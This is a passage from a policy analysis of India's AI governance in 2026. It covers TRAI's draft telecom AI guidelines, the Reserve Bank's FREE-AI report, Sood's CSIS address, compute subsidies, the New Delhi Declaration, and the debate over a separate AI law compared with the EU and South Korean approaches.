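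2. **Approval.** Before the operator used the filter, it would have to validate it and assess its impact, and a designated officer would have to approve it. A good assessment would include callers who resemble spammers, such as clinics and schools.
3. **Supervision.** Employees would monitor the filter and correct its mistakes. A committee led by a senior executive would review the operator's AI systems at least once a year, according to Kumar (2026), in *TRAI proposes AI safety panels at telecom firms*.
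4. **Complaints and reports.** The operator would record the clinic's complaint in a database of AI-related harm to users, along with how it resolved the complaint. A second database would hold all AI incidents. The operator would have to investigate each one and report the critical and high-severity ones to TRAI.

The last step depends on definitions that TRAI has yet to write. Free Press Journal's *Human Oversight, Incident Reporting Mandatory* notes that the draft has four levels of severity but no criteria for them and no reporting deadlines. If operators grade each complaint separately instead of the whole fault, a fault that blocks 400,000 calls a day could look trivial because each complaint might cover only one clinic's calls. An operator worried about a penalty may also be tempted to grade an incident as "moderate", the highest level it does not have to report.

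Most of the disclosure would go to the regulator. That would help TRAI find faults that affect many people, but the clinic first needs to know that software is blocking its calls. A notice to the clinic, with a way to reach a person, would help it more than an entry in a database. Lahoti warned in September about systems that identify legitimate customers as harmful.

TRAI also needs to define a "modification", because operators would have to repeat their assessments before modifying a system. If every update counted, an operator with 40 AI systems, each updated weekly by its supplier, would have to do 2,080 assessments a year, or about eight every working day. Employees would soon approve them without much thought. Operators could instead test minor updates automatically and do a full assessment for changes that affect who gets blocked or cut off.

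These automatic tests would be closer to the white paper's approach than most of TRAI's draft, which relies heavily on policies, committees and an officer's approval. A techno-legal version might prevent the network from running any model without a valid test certificate, or switch to a simpler system when the AI fails. In his speech, Lahoti asked whether services could continue when an AI function became unavailable.

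The draft is clearer about responsibility. An operator would answer for what its AI systems do, whether it built or bought them. The clinic would not have to prove which company made the mistake, and the Reserve Bank committee takes the same approach to banks. The draft puts no direct duty on equipment makers such as Nokia and Ericsson, so a small operator with little bargaining power may struggle to get the test results it needs from them.

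None of this is binding yet. An official statement quoted in IANS's *TRAI releases draft guidelines on responsible use of AI in telecommunication networks* (2026) presents the draft as a way to apply the 2025 Guidelines consistently in telecoms. TRAI's founding statute also lets it make regulations and issue directions to operators. How much it can do about an operator that ignores the final text will depend on whether it uses one of these powers or issues guidelines.

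Comments were due by 27 November, but TRAI later issued an extension letter, and its website still listed the consultation as open on 5 December. The extension is weak evidence of opposition, because the site shows extensions for 26 of the 30 consultations listed since August 2024. TRAI has not set a date for a final decision or given an estimate of compliance costs.

### The Reserve Bank's committee on finance

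In the 2025 report known as FREE-AI, a Reserve Bank committee made 26 recommendations for banks and other financial firms, which the Reserve Bank already regulates closely. Many resemble TRAI's draft, although the two documents differ on disclosure and on how to treat mistakes.

| | Telecom draft, October 2026 | Finance report, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote it | The regulator | A committee that the regulator appointed |
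| Internal control | Board-approved policy, safety committee, approval of each system | Board-approved policy, with stricter checks for riskier uses |
| Disclosure | Serious incidents reported to TRAI | Incidents reported to the Reserve Bank; AI use described in annual reports |
| Responsibility | Operator answers for AI it builds or buys | Firm remains liable for customers' losses |
| Attitude to mistakes | Investigation of every incident | Leniency for first-time or one-off errors, if the firm took precautions |
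| Legal status | Draft for comment | Recommendations |

The Reserve Bank's leniency would be worth copying in telecoms, where it would make operators less tempted to grade a serious incident as moderate. It should cover only the regulator's penalties, so that customers could still recover their losses. Investors and journalists can use annual reports to compare what banks say about their AI, but only TRAI would see telecom operators' incident reports.

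The finance report has already influenced telecoms indirectly, because TRAI's draft applies the 2025 Guidelines, which took their principles from that report. The report's recommendations do not bind banks until the Reserve Bank puts them into its own directions. The Reserve Bank can do this without Parliament, as it did when it required transparency and consent in automated lending.

If every regulator writes its own version, companies that work in several sectors may have to follow more than one for the same system. A telecom company that also runs a payments business could have to classify a fraud detector by TRAI's three risk levels, follow the Reserve Bank's rules for the same detector, and use CERT-In's four levels for a security audit. The AIGEG has no regulators among its members, so the regulators would have to settle such differences elsewhere.

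### The case against self-regulation

Tech Policy Press criticised the 2025 Guidelines for leaving liability vague and relying on self-regulation. JSA describes a mix of compulsory compliance with existing law and voluntary transparency. A court or regulator still has to decide what graded liability means for a particular victim. A company can cite its voluntary commitments as evidence of good conduct even if nobody has checked them.

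Defenders of the government's approach reply that early fixed rules would burden small firms and soon be out of date. COAI (2022), the telecom operators' industry association, made a related argument to TRAI before ChatGPT existed. It said that legislation was premature because the technology was at an early stage, and that legislating could stifle innovation. The operators did want a body representing different interests to develop a framework of principles in due course.

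The argument about outdated rules is strong against detailed technical requirements, since a rule that named one method of watermarking might be obsolete within a year. The argument is much weaker against duties to test a system, record its failures and compensate the people it harms, which make sense whatever the technology. COAI's point about early technology is also weaker than it was in 2022, because operators now use AI on hundreds of millions of calls a day.

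The burden on small firms is a better objection, and it may apply to TRAI's draft. According to Digital Watch, TRAI's earlier approach left low-risk uses to self-regulation and kept stricter duties for high-risk ones. Under the draft, a designated officer would have to approve every AI system. A local internet provider with a simple customer-service chatbot would need a board-approved policy, a committee and two databases, much as Reliance Jio would. TRAI could let small providers keep a short register of low-risk systems and share a committee, while still requiring full assessments of any system that could cut customers off.

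The criticism is harder to answer for people outside these sectors. Employers do not need a licence from a regulator concerned with AI to screen job applicants with software, and a state welfare department does not answer to TRAI or the Reserve Bank for how its software matches names. Someone wrongly rejected by such software has whatever rights existing statutes and the courts provide, and a company's voluntary promise to test for bias may add very little to them.

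## Sood's address to CSIS in Washington

A week after the white paper appeared, Sood described India's approach by video from New Delhi to a conference in Washington. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, held the conference on 30 January 2026 as an official event before the AI Impact Summit, according to CSIS's *Exploring Global AI Policy Priorities Ahead of the India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

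The best-known description of Sood's talk comes from IANS's headline, *India is pursuing trust-based AI governance vision*. "Trust-based" seems to be the reporter's phrase, since it doesn't appear in the article's quotations from Sood. The other press account, Jayaraman's (2026) *India-AI Impact Summit 2026 to Focus on "People, Planet, and Progress"*, does not use it.

### AI governance as economic policy

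Sood argued that AI has spread from isolated uses inside companies to the "digital backbone of economies", and that investment in generative AI and the electricity needs of data centres are both rising. According to Jayaraman, Sood used figures from the International Energy Agency. Data centres consumed 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity, and the agency projects that they will consume 945 terawatt-hours by 2030, growth of about 15 per cent a year. Sood concluded that AI governance is "a core element of economic strategy, public trust, and sustainable development".

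These figures show that AI matters to the economy, but a government could just as easily use them to justify regulating as little as possible. The argument for safeguards also depends on the first principle of the 2025 Guidelines, which holds that people will not adopt AI widely unless they trust it, so safeguards help growth. This argument is weak for welfare software. Families in Telangana had to go through Samagra Vedika whether they trusted it or not, so the state has little reason to protect them for the sake of adoption.

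IANS also reported that Sood preferred safeguards and flexibility to "rigid regulation", again in the reporter's words. The keynote speaker, the software entrepreneur Romesh Wadhwani, said more bluntly that no major Indian law significantly slowed practical innovation in AI. Both descriptions fit India's treatment of AI developers, but they fit its treatment of online platforms less well, because the labelling rules that MeitY issued 11 days after the talk set a three-hour limit for removing content.

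### The report he cited

According to IANS, Sood said India had recently released a "National AI Governance Report" that set out a techno-legal approach. No Indian document has that title. He probably meant the white paper, which his office had published seven days earlier and which deals almost entirely with that approach. But he may have meant the 2025 Guidelines, which he had unveiled 12 weeks before the address. The word "National" fits the Guidelines better, and in them MeitY's committee also described India's approach as a techno-legal framework, supported by voluntary measures and digital public infrastructure.

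The white paper is an explanatory document, and Sood's office does not adopt its views. If he was citing it rather than the Guidelines, which are government policy, his listeners may have mistaken its views for a national position.

### Cheap computing and the demand for it

Sood correctly told the conference that India had made subsidised computing available to start-ups, researchers and universities at well below average world prices. The Press Information Bureau's *Democratising AI in India* (2026), published 11 days later, reports that more than 38,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips commonly used to train AI) were available at ₹65 an hour.

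Companies bid to supply these chips by the hour, and the IndiaAI Mission pays up to 40 per cent of an eligible user's bill (NeGD, 2025). The government does not own most of the chips. The headline price is an average across many kinds of chip, and the more powerful ones cost more.

| One hour on one GPU | Price |
|---|---|
| Subsidised rate that officials quote | ₹65 |
| Average lowest bid, before subsidy | about ₹115 |
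| Lowest bid for an Nvidia H100, before subsidy | about ₹140 |
| The same H100 after a 40 per cent subsidy | about ₹84 |
| World market rate, by the IT minister's estimate | about ₹216 to ₹259 |

The bids come from Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026), and Vaishnaw's estimate of the world rate, $2.50 to $3, comes from Outlook Business' *AI Compute In India To Cost Less Than Half Of Global Rates*. The unsubsidised average is less than half the world rate only at the top of his range, but the subsidised price is less than half anywhere in that range. A start-up that trained a model on 64 H100s for 30 days would use 46,080 GPU-hours and pay about ₹3.9 million, compared with ₹10 million to ₹12 million at his world rate.

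Demand has been disappointing. By August 2026 the government had approved 237 projects for a total of 9.318 million subsidised GPU-hours, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). A pool of 38,000 GPUs can supply 912,000 GPU-hours a day, so the approved total equals just over ten days of its capacity. The total may leave out computing that the mission grants separately to companies building foundation models, and suppliers can have other customers. But a senior official told Business Standard in October that there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now".

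In response, the government plans to guarantee demand itself by buying five years of GPU time from the winners of the latest bidding round, which is for another 10,000 GPUs. It would pass that time on to applicants as they come. Buying every hour at the earlier average price would cost about ₹50 billion. According to Sachdeva, in *Accessing AI Data*, the mission's whole computing budget is ₹45.6 billion, so the government must be expecting much lower prices, fewer hours or more money. The guarantee will reassure suppliers and their investors, but taxpayers will pay for idle chips if demand stays low.

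Sahdev (2026), in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, argues that computing gets cheaper every year without government help, while good data in Indian languages does not appear by itself. The mission's budget for its datasets platform is about ₹2 billion, one twenty-third of its budget for computing. An hourly subsidy is reasonable to defend, because a start-up training a model this year has to pay this year's prices and the government can end the subsidy when prices fall. A five-year purchase is harder to defend, because it commits public money to chips that may be outdated well before the five years are over.

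### Datasets, models and standards

Sood said the national data platform, AIKosh, hosted thousands of datasets and models. It had thousands of datasets at the time, but fewer than 300 models.

| Date of count | Datasets | Models |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 5,722 | 251 |
| 10 February 2026 | 7,541 | 273 |
| 15 February 2026 | more than 9,500 | 273 |
| 2 August 2026 | 13,970 | 329 |

The first three rows are from government documents and the last is from Sachdeva. The jump of about 2,000 datasets in five days suggests either a bulk upload or figures that officials collected at different times. Either way, the number of datasets is a poor measure of what developers can do with them, since one carefully labelled set of chest X-rays may be more useful to a hospital than a thousand tables of rainfall.

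Some of the datasets are also not freely available. Contributors can require users to get their approval before downloading a file, or keep the file private and grant access themselves. By August users had made 55,706 downloads, an average of about four per dataset or model on the platform. Sachdeva reports that Sarvam AI and BharatGen, two of the Indian groups building language models, have trained on AIKosh data, but she adds that the ministry set no targets and has no figures on whether the downloads were useful.

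Sood's claim about building Indian models has held up better. The government had selected 20 proposals by August, and Sarvam had released models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, according to ANI.

Sood also mentioned India's role in international standards bodies. The Bureau of Indian Standards is a member of the committee that wrote ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI systems, but membership doesn't show how much influence India has. A February 2026 summary of MeitY's Guidelines lists contributing to the development of standards among the long-term tasks. Before that, India is to publish common standards of its own on subjects such as fairness and content authentication, which will give it more to offer abroad.

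### What the summit agreed about access

Sood mainly hoped the summit would spread computing power, data and foundation models more widely, so that they are "not concentrated in a few geographies or companies". Countries could then build AI for their own languages and public services. The idea comes from his office's first white paper, which describes concentration in a few global firms and large cities as an obstacle to innovation, according to KNN India's *PSA White Paper Outlines Need For Affordable, Inclusive Access To AI Compute* (2025). India led the summit's working group on access with Egypt and Kenya.

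The summit ended with the New Delhi Declaration. The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) puts the number of endorsements on 21 February at 88, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later total of 91. The United States and China both endorsed it (Nolan, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, 2026), which is an achievement given how much they disagree about AI. Their endorsement was probably easier to get because the declaration is not binding.

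Its main result on access is a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI. In the official text from the Ministry of External Affairs, the signatories "take note of" the charter as a "voluntary and non-binding" framework, so no country has to share chips or datasets. Diplomats generally use "take note of" to acknowledge a document without endorsing it.

Suppose a university in Nairobi wants to train a speech model in Luo, a language spoken in western Kenya. The charter does not entitle it to time on India's GPUs or anyone else's. Low demand for India's GPUs may help it more. Officials told Business Standard in October that the government was likely to encourage its suppliers to sell spare capacity to customers anywhere in the world. The university could then buy GPU time from those suppliers as well, at a commercial rate higher than the prices Indian users pay.

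Private investment also spreads AI less widely than it may seem. Google is building a $15 billion AI centre in Visakhapatnam, on India's east coast, and Amazon's cloud business is investing $8.3 billion in a data centre in Maharashtra, according to the Press Information Bureau. These projects address only the geographic half of Sood's concern, because they move computing power to a new country but leave it with the same few companies.

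Safety was less prominent at the summit. The declaration supports a Trusted AI Commons, which The Week describes as a shared collection of technical tools, benchmarks and best practices. The commons could save small countries from writing their own tests, provided that others contribute tests to it. India is poorly placed to lead by example, because its own AI Safety Institute had not published a benchmark by December. AI companies made separate voluntary commitments, including one to test their models in more languages.

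Sood had wanted progress on governance and safety as well as access. CSIS's *Outcomes from the India AI Summit* (2026) describes the meeting as a shift beyond those subjects towards using AI for development. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), an essay collection from Carnegie India, traces the same change through the summits that began at Bletchley Park, under the heading "From Safety to Impact". The change suits countries that have seen few benefits from AI so far. But they will also need ways to test the systems they adopt, often from foreign suppliers who know little about local conditions.

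### Whether "trust-based" adds a commitment

A "trust-based" approach could mean that the public should be able to trust AI systems. MeitY's committee used the idea this way in the Guidelines, where trust has to extend to the technology, the companies that build it, the institutions that supervise it and the people who use it.

It could also mean that the government trusts companies to behave well. Indian law already uses the phrase in roughly this sense. Parliament passed the Jan Vishwas ("people's trust") Act in 2023 to further "trust-based governance". The Act removed or reduced criminal penalties for minor offences, many of them by businesses. The contrast with rigid regulation in the IANS report suggests this second meaning.

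The two meanings of trust can lead governments to treat companies' claims differently. If a lender says its credit model is fair, a government that trusts companies may accept the statement, while one that wants the public to trust the model has a reason to ask for the error rates. The techno-legal approach is closer to the second position because its best controls, such as the ₹50 limit on the widow's agent, reduce the need for trust.

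More trust is not always better, either. The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in *A Question of Trust* (2002) that people need to be able to place their trust in those who deserve it. In Bismillah Bee's case, officials wrongly trusted Samagra Vedika. A survey showing that Indians trust AI would therefore be weak evidence that the government had protected them.

"Trust-based" has no clear test, unlike "techno-legal", which can be tested in particular cases, for example by checking whether a log has gaps. Neither account of the talk suggests that Sood offered a test for "trust-based". The term is best read as a friendly description for a foreign audience, and the wording is probably a journalist's.

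Sood said the measure of the summit's success would be whether AI's capability "translates into widely shared public value". MeitY could apply the same test to the IndiaAI Mission by publishing who received the 9.3 million GPU-hours, how many of those hours went to users outside the largest cities, and which of the 237 projects produced something people now use.

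## Whether India needs a separate AI law

When Sood spoke to the CSIS conference in January 2026, the government held that India did not need a general AI law. By October, the IT minister was telling audiences that it did need one. Jain, Thakur and Agarwal wrote the white paper under the earlier policy, so the change raises the question of whether their framework still has a purpose.

### The case for doing without one

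Instead of a single AI statute, the white paper calls for governance that operates inside AI systems, backed by existing laws, Bansal reported. If the trouble with law is that Parliament acts slowly and courts act after the harm, another statute would have the same faults. The paper does leave room for smaller legislative changes. Its AI Governance Group would look for gaps and recommend amendments, according to Lokmat Times.

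Officials had taken the same position a month earlier. On 16 December 2025 S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at MeitY, said a standalone law was unlikely at that stage and that the government would use the DPDP Act and intellectual property law (Singh, 2025, *India not planning separate AI law; Digital India Act remains stalled*). Three days later the government told the upper house of Parliament that existing laws and sector regulators were adequate. It listed bias, discrimination and exclusion among AI's possible harms, and said the Information Technology Act and data protection law could deal with many of the risks (EconoTimes, 2026, *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks*). Neither law contains a general ban on discrimination, so they were poorly suited to those harms.

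Ravindran, who chaired the committee behind the 2025 Guidelines, said its members avoided the word "regulation" because they did not want people to see the document as something that "throttles AI adoption", LexisNexis reported. Patel (2026) called the policy a gamble in *India bets big on existing laws to regulate AI*, published two days before the white paper.

Events in 2026 gave the policy some support. The Reserve Bank acted on AI risks faster than Parliament could have. In early June it gave banks until the end of the month to submit board-approved assessments of their exposure to cyberattacks using the most advanced AI. On 24 June it published draft guidance on managing the risks of models, including AI models that banks buy from outside suppliers. The courts also ruled in two cases involving AI without needing an AI statute. On 2 July the Supreme Court set aside two tribunals' orders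 because they relied on precedents that AI had invented, according to IAPP. Later that month the Delhi High Court refused the news agency ANI interim relief against OpenAI, provisionally finding that copyright law's fair-dealing exception covered the storage of ANI's work for training.

But courts can only decide the cases people bring. On 5 August the Bombay High Court ordered platforms to remove deepfakes that falsely linked cabinet minister Nitin Gadkari and his family to wrongdoing. IAPP reports that the judges also asked why platforms had no effective way to deal with clearly abusive material unless the victim went to court.

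### How the official position changed

On 30 March 2026, Parliament's Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology made the year's first formal call for an AI law, asking the government to consider "comprehensive legislation to prevent the misuse of AI". The committee's chairman, Nishikant Dubey, belongs to the ruling party. Singh (2026) reports in *Communications and Information Technology Committee calls for comprehensive AI law* that MeitY had maintained that existing rules, including the new three-hour limit for removing deepfakes, were sufficient.

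The committee's recommendation takes up only part of one paragraph at the end of a report of more than 220 pages, and the committee did not suggest what the law should require or who should enforce it. It cited binding laws in several other countries and the need to protect people, especially women and children, from fraud, intimidation and deepfakes. It also wanted the government to speed up its draft changes to the IT Rules and consider age limits for some platforms, according to PRS Legislative Research's *Standing Committee Report Summary* (2026). In August the committee welcomed MeitY's draft amendments on deepfakes and asked the government to bring them to Parliament quickly, The Week (2026) reported. Those amendments would meet part of the committee's concern without a separate AI law.

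MeitY's officials began to change their position soon afterwards. At the end of April they told Aryan that the AIGEG, the new inter-ministerial group, would probably seek a unified legal framework for every company offering AI in India, including developers of language models and chatbots. One official explained that the existing rules for internet companies did not fit because AI "presents a different set of challenges".

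Vaishnaw said much the same on 11 June, when he told the Press Trust of India that a new AI law was needed because the world had changed since Parliament passed the Information Technology Act in 2000. This is true but doesn't explain the timing, since the government was content with the Act as recently as December. On 3 July Krishnan said that existing law had so far been enough to deal with deepfakes but "probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation" (The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026)). On 9 July he said the ministry would start talking to interested groups and drafting a law.

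Krishnan gave a better explanation later that month. He told an interviewer that the United States had been the loudest opponent of AI regulation, and "today they're regulating access to certain frontier models" (Prokerala, *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus*, 2026). India had less reason to fear looking hostile to innovation once the United States had begun restricting access. The models themselves probably mattered too. In June, a deputy governor of the Reserve Bank had confirmed that the government was discussing models in the class of Mythos, which Anthropic has restricted.

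On 8 October, at the launch of a World Bank report on AI, Vaishnaw promised that MeitY would publish a consultation paper within a month as the basis for regulation. He wanted the paper to focus on safety above all, and also to cover deepfakes, retraining for workers, and making sure that AI left nobody behind. Business Today's *‘Time has come’* (2026) took its headline from his speech.

On 23 October, at a conference in New Delhi, he went further and said that AI's risks now warranted a law as well as additional regulation. He gave no date for the law and did not set out the duties it would impose, and according to EconoTimes he did not say why the government had changed its mind. CERT-In's warning about AI agents inside Indian organisations came out between the two speeches and may have led him to use stronger language in the second.

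The paper was due by 8 November. On 6 December, Hindustan Times reported that it was late, that MeitY had cited developments in advanced AI models, and that the delay came amid global concern about AI and encryption. The day before, Anthropic and OpenAI had jointly announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The paper was already four weeks overdue by then, so the announcement explains little of the delay unless the Indian government knew about it in advance.

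MeitY is waiting because advanced models are still developing. That is an understandable reason to delay a bill but a weaker one to delay a consultation paper, in which the ministry only has to ask good questions. Models will have developed further by the time MeitY is ready, so the same reason would justify delaying the paper indefinitely.

### A farmer, a free app and a foreign model

The evidence ministries gave the parliamentary committee is more useful than the committee's recommendation. The agriculture ministry listed the reasons farmers hesitate to use AI, including that nobody knows who is liable if the system recommends, say, the wrong dose of fertiliser and the crop is lost.

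A farmer might lose a crop worth ₹60,000 after following advice from a free app that an Indian start-up built on an American company's model. The Consumer Protection Act does not cover free services, and the DPDP Act would not help because nobody misused his personal data. He could sue for negligence, but he would have to prove which company had been careless, and the case could easily cost more than the crop was worth.

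The white paper's controls would give a farmer harmed by an app's advice better evidence, since a good log would show what dose the app recommended and whether the error came from the model, but they would not entitle him to compensation. A statute could make the start-up that offers the app liable to him directly and let it recover the loss from the model's American developer, much as the Reserve Bank's committee proposed for banks. The start-up might then withdraw the app, leaving farmers with no other source of advice worse off. Parliament could limit this risk by capping the liability or by protecting companies that had an agronomist check the app's recommendations.

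The start-up's right to recover is of little use if it cannot enforce it against the developer. A statute could require large foreign developers to appoint a representative in India who must answer orders and produce records. Without such a statute, the government has to use its influence as a customer. In November officials were considering asking critical sectors such as defence and aerospace to prefer Indian models and avoid foreign frontier systems, according to Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026). That may protect the armed forces, but it would not restrict which models the start-up can build on.

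Penalties have a similar gap. The committee's report mentions fines of up to ₹2.5 billion under the DPDP Act as a deterrent to reckless uses of AI. The Act reserves that maximum for companies that fail to secure personal data, and a wrong fertiliser dose involves no personal data.

Parliament could close some gaps with a small amendment to a single Act. In the monsoon session, the opposition MP Manish Tewari asked whether chatbots count as intermediaries, which decides whether section 79 of the Information Technology Act can protect them from liability. Jitin Prasada, the junior IT minister, replied that it depends on the service, what the AI does in it, and the applicable rules. His answer is probably accurate, but a company needs a clearer one before it launches a product.

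### The state's own use of AI

People harmed by the decisions of AI systems they never use have the strongest claim to new legislation, but a new law may leave them out. MeitY told the parliamentary committee that it looks at AI through the prism of "user harm or derived user harm". The white paper distinguishes users from subjects, and MeitY's framing misses the subjects. For example, a family that Samagra Vedika removed from the food rolls was subject to the system's decision but had never used it.

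The home ministry told the committee that the next version of the national police database would use AI to predict "risk scores" for people and to forecast where crimes will happen. The database would also use entity resolution to link records across states, according to ThePrint's *India developing lethal autonomous weapon systems, database of citizens’ crime risk* (2026). The same technique confused Bismillah Bee's husband with a stranger who owned a car. The stakes are higher in policing, because a man whom the software confused with a burglar could face repeated questioning without ever learning why.

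The committee's report presents the DPDP Act as a safeguard against unlawful profiling and AI-based surveillance, including by the state. But most of the Act's duties don't apply to data that authorities process to prevent, detect or investigate offences, and this exemption probably covers these risk scores. The white paper's audit trail would help only if someone outside the police could read it.

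A statute could require an independent test of the error rate before the police use such a system, and create a body to hear complaints afterwards. It could also require notice to the person affected wherever secrecy is unnecessary, as it nearly always is in welfare. Vaishnaw included none of these measures in the subjects he listed in October. He did promise to select approved companies to bid for government AI projects, according to *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw* (Aryan, 2026). Approving suppliers would provide a check on the product, but a person it misidentified would still have nowhere to appeal.

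### What Europe and South Korea chose

The government has long said it will not copy either the European Union's AI Act or the lighter approach the United States first took. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which falls between the two, took effect on 22 January 2026, the day before OPSA released the white paper.

| | EU AI Act | South Korea's AI Basic Act | India, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force in stages since February 2025, with the main high-risk rules postponed | In force, with at least a year's grace before fines | No general AI law |
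| Foreign developers | Developers of high-risk systems and most general-purpose models must appoint a representative in the EU | Large ones must appoint a representative in Korea | No AI-specific duty |
| Most powerful models | Developers must assess and reduce serious risks; the European Commission can demand access to test a model | Developers must assess and reduce risks | Voluntary testing |
| Highest fine | 7 per cent of worldwide turnover for banned uses, 3 per cent for most other breaches | 30 million won, about $20,000 | None specific to AI |
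| People affected by a decision | Right to complain; right to an explanation of some high-risk decisions | Explanation as a general principle, where feasible | Whatever other statutes and the courts provide |

The Korean fine is too small to deter a large company, so the law relies on companies wanting to stay on good terms with the government. The Act's drafting is more useful to India than its penalty. The Act defines an "affected person" separately from a user, a distinction the white paper also makes. It also leaves many details to a decree that the government can change without going back to parliament.

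The European fines are large enough to matter. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, and a company with worldwide sales of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion for breaking them. But the EU postponed its main rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards companies needed were not ready. India would face the same problem if it passed a law before anyone had worked out, for example, how to test a credit model for caste bias.

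Even the EU's AI Act would not entitle the farmer to his ₹60,000, because it does not deal with compensation. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. The EU's revised law on defective products covers software sold from 9 December 2026, but it excludes damage to property used only for work, such as a commercial crop. A "comprehensive" AI law can therefore leave open who must compensate the victim, so India should draft a specific liability rule rather than assume that a broader AI law will provide one.

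### Time, cost and discretion

A new AI Act would not help anyone soon. The main duties in the DPDP Act will take effect three years and nine months after Parliament passed it. If Parliament passed an AI Act at the end of 2027 and the government took as long to bring it into force, companies would have to comply from about September 2031. The Reserve Bank and the telecom regulator will have to deal with most problems before then.

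Krishnan has acknowledged a related difficulty, that the law has to keep pace with the technology without stifling it. Legislators can deal with part of this by writing the duty to test powerful models before release into the Act and leaving technical details, such as the definition of "powerful", to rules. The definition will certainly become obsolete, but the duty is unlikely to.

They can also spare small companies by choosing the threshold well. The EU and South Korea both use the amount of computation that went into training. A common estimate is

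operations = 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

Sarvam's larger model has 105 billion parameters. Training a model of that size on 10 trillion tokens would take about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations if it used every parameter for every token. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, and South Korea's threshold for its safety duties is 10²⁶. A testing duty set at either level would cover the largest foreign models but not this one. That answers much of the argument that a law would crush Indian start-ups, at least for this duty. The threshold would need regular review, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same computation.

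The worry about what the government would do with a new law is harder to dismiss. The parliamentary committee asked for legislation against the "misuse of AI", a phrase broad enough to cover a satirical video. A loosely worded Act could also give MeitY a firm basis for demands like the one it dropped in 2024, that companies get permission before offering under-tested models. A law meant to protect the public should therefore also limit officials, by requiring them to publish reasons for their decisions and allowing appeals to someone outside the ministry.

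Critics of the present policy mostly object to its lack of enforcement. Pandey (2026), in *India's Soft Law Approach Towards AI Governance*, finds gaps in accountability, enforcement and the protection of rights, and looks to Britain and Singapore for lessons. Neither country had a general AI law at the time, so the comparison supports stronger regulators as much as a statute. Strengthening regulators seems right for banking and telecoms, where India has capable regulators that have not fully used their powers. It doesn't help in welfare, policing or private hiring, where no regulator has that role.

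### How a law could give the technical controls force

Vaishnaw still supports the white paper's techno-legal approach. When he promised the consultation paper in a speech, he said that legislation alone could not govern AI and that "we have to bring a techno-legal solution", according to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). A statute could give the white paper's controls the formal legal recognition that many of them lack.

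The EU has a method for this that India could adapt. If a company follows an officially recognised technical standard, regulators presume that it has met the corresponding duty in the AI Act. An Indian version might work like this for software that screens job applicants:

1. Parliament forbids employers to use software that unfairly rejects applicants because of caste, sex, religion or disability, and names a regulator.
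2. The AI Safety Institute designs a test that compares error rates between groups, and the regulator publishes it for comment and then recognises it.
3. A company that passes the test and keeps the required logs is presumed to have complied.
4. A rejected applicant can still challenge that presumption with evidence, and the regulator can fine a company that skipped the test or falsified the result.

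Companies would gain certainty and a reason to install the controls, which the white paper's voluntary incentives may not provide. The fourth step matters because any fixed test encourages companies to build for the test. A model could pass separate tests for caste and sex bias and still reject nearly every Dalit woman. If passing gave the company complete immunity, these women would be worse off than under ordinary law.

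India does not need to put all this in one statute. The best case is for a short Act that fills the gaps existing regulators cannot. It would cover the most powerful models, including foreign ones, set a basic rule on liability, and create rights to notice and appeal that bind government departments as well as companies. Amendments to existing Acts could do the rest. The government could also use the proposed Digital India Act, which is meant to replace the Information Technology Act and cover AI. The parliamentary committee hoped that it would pass soon, but three months earlier Medianama had described it as stalled, and tying AI rules to it could delay both.

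Much depends on what Vaishnaw means by giving industry the primary responsibility for AI's risks. Companies have to do most of the testing because they have the models and the engineers. But if the law also let them choose the tests and judge the results, the rejected applicant would still be relying on the company's word.
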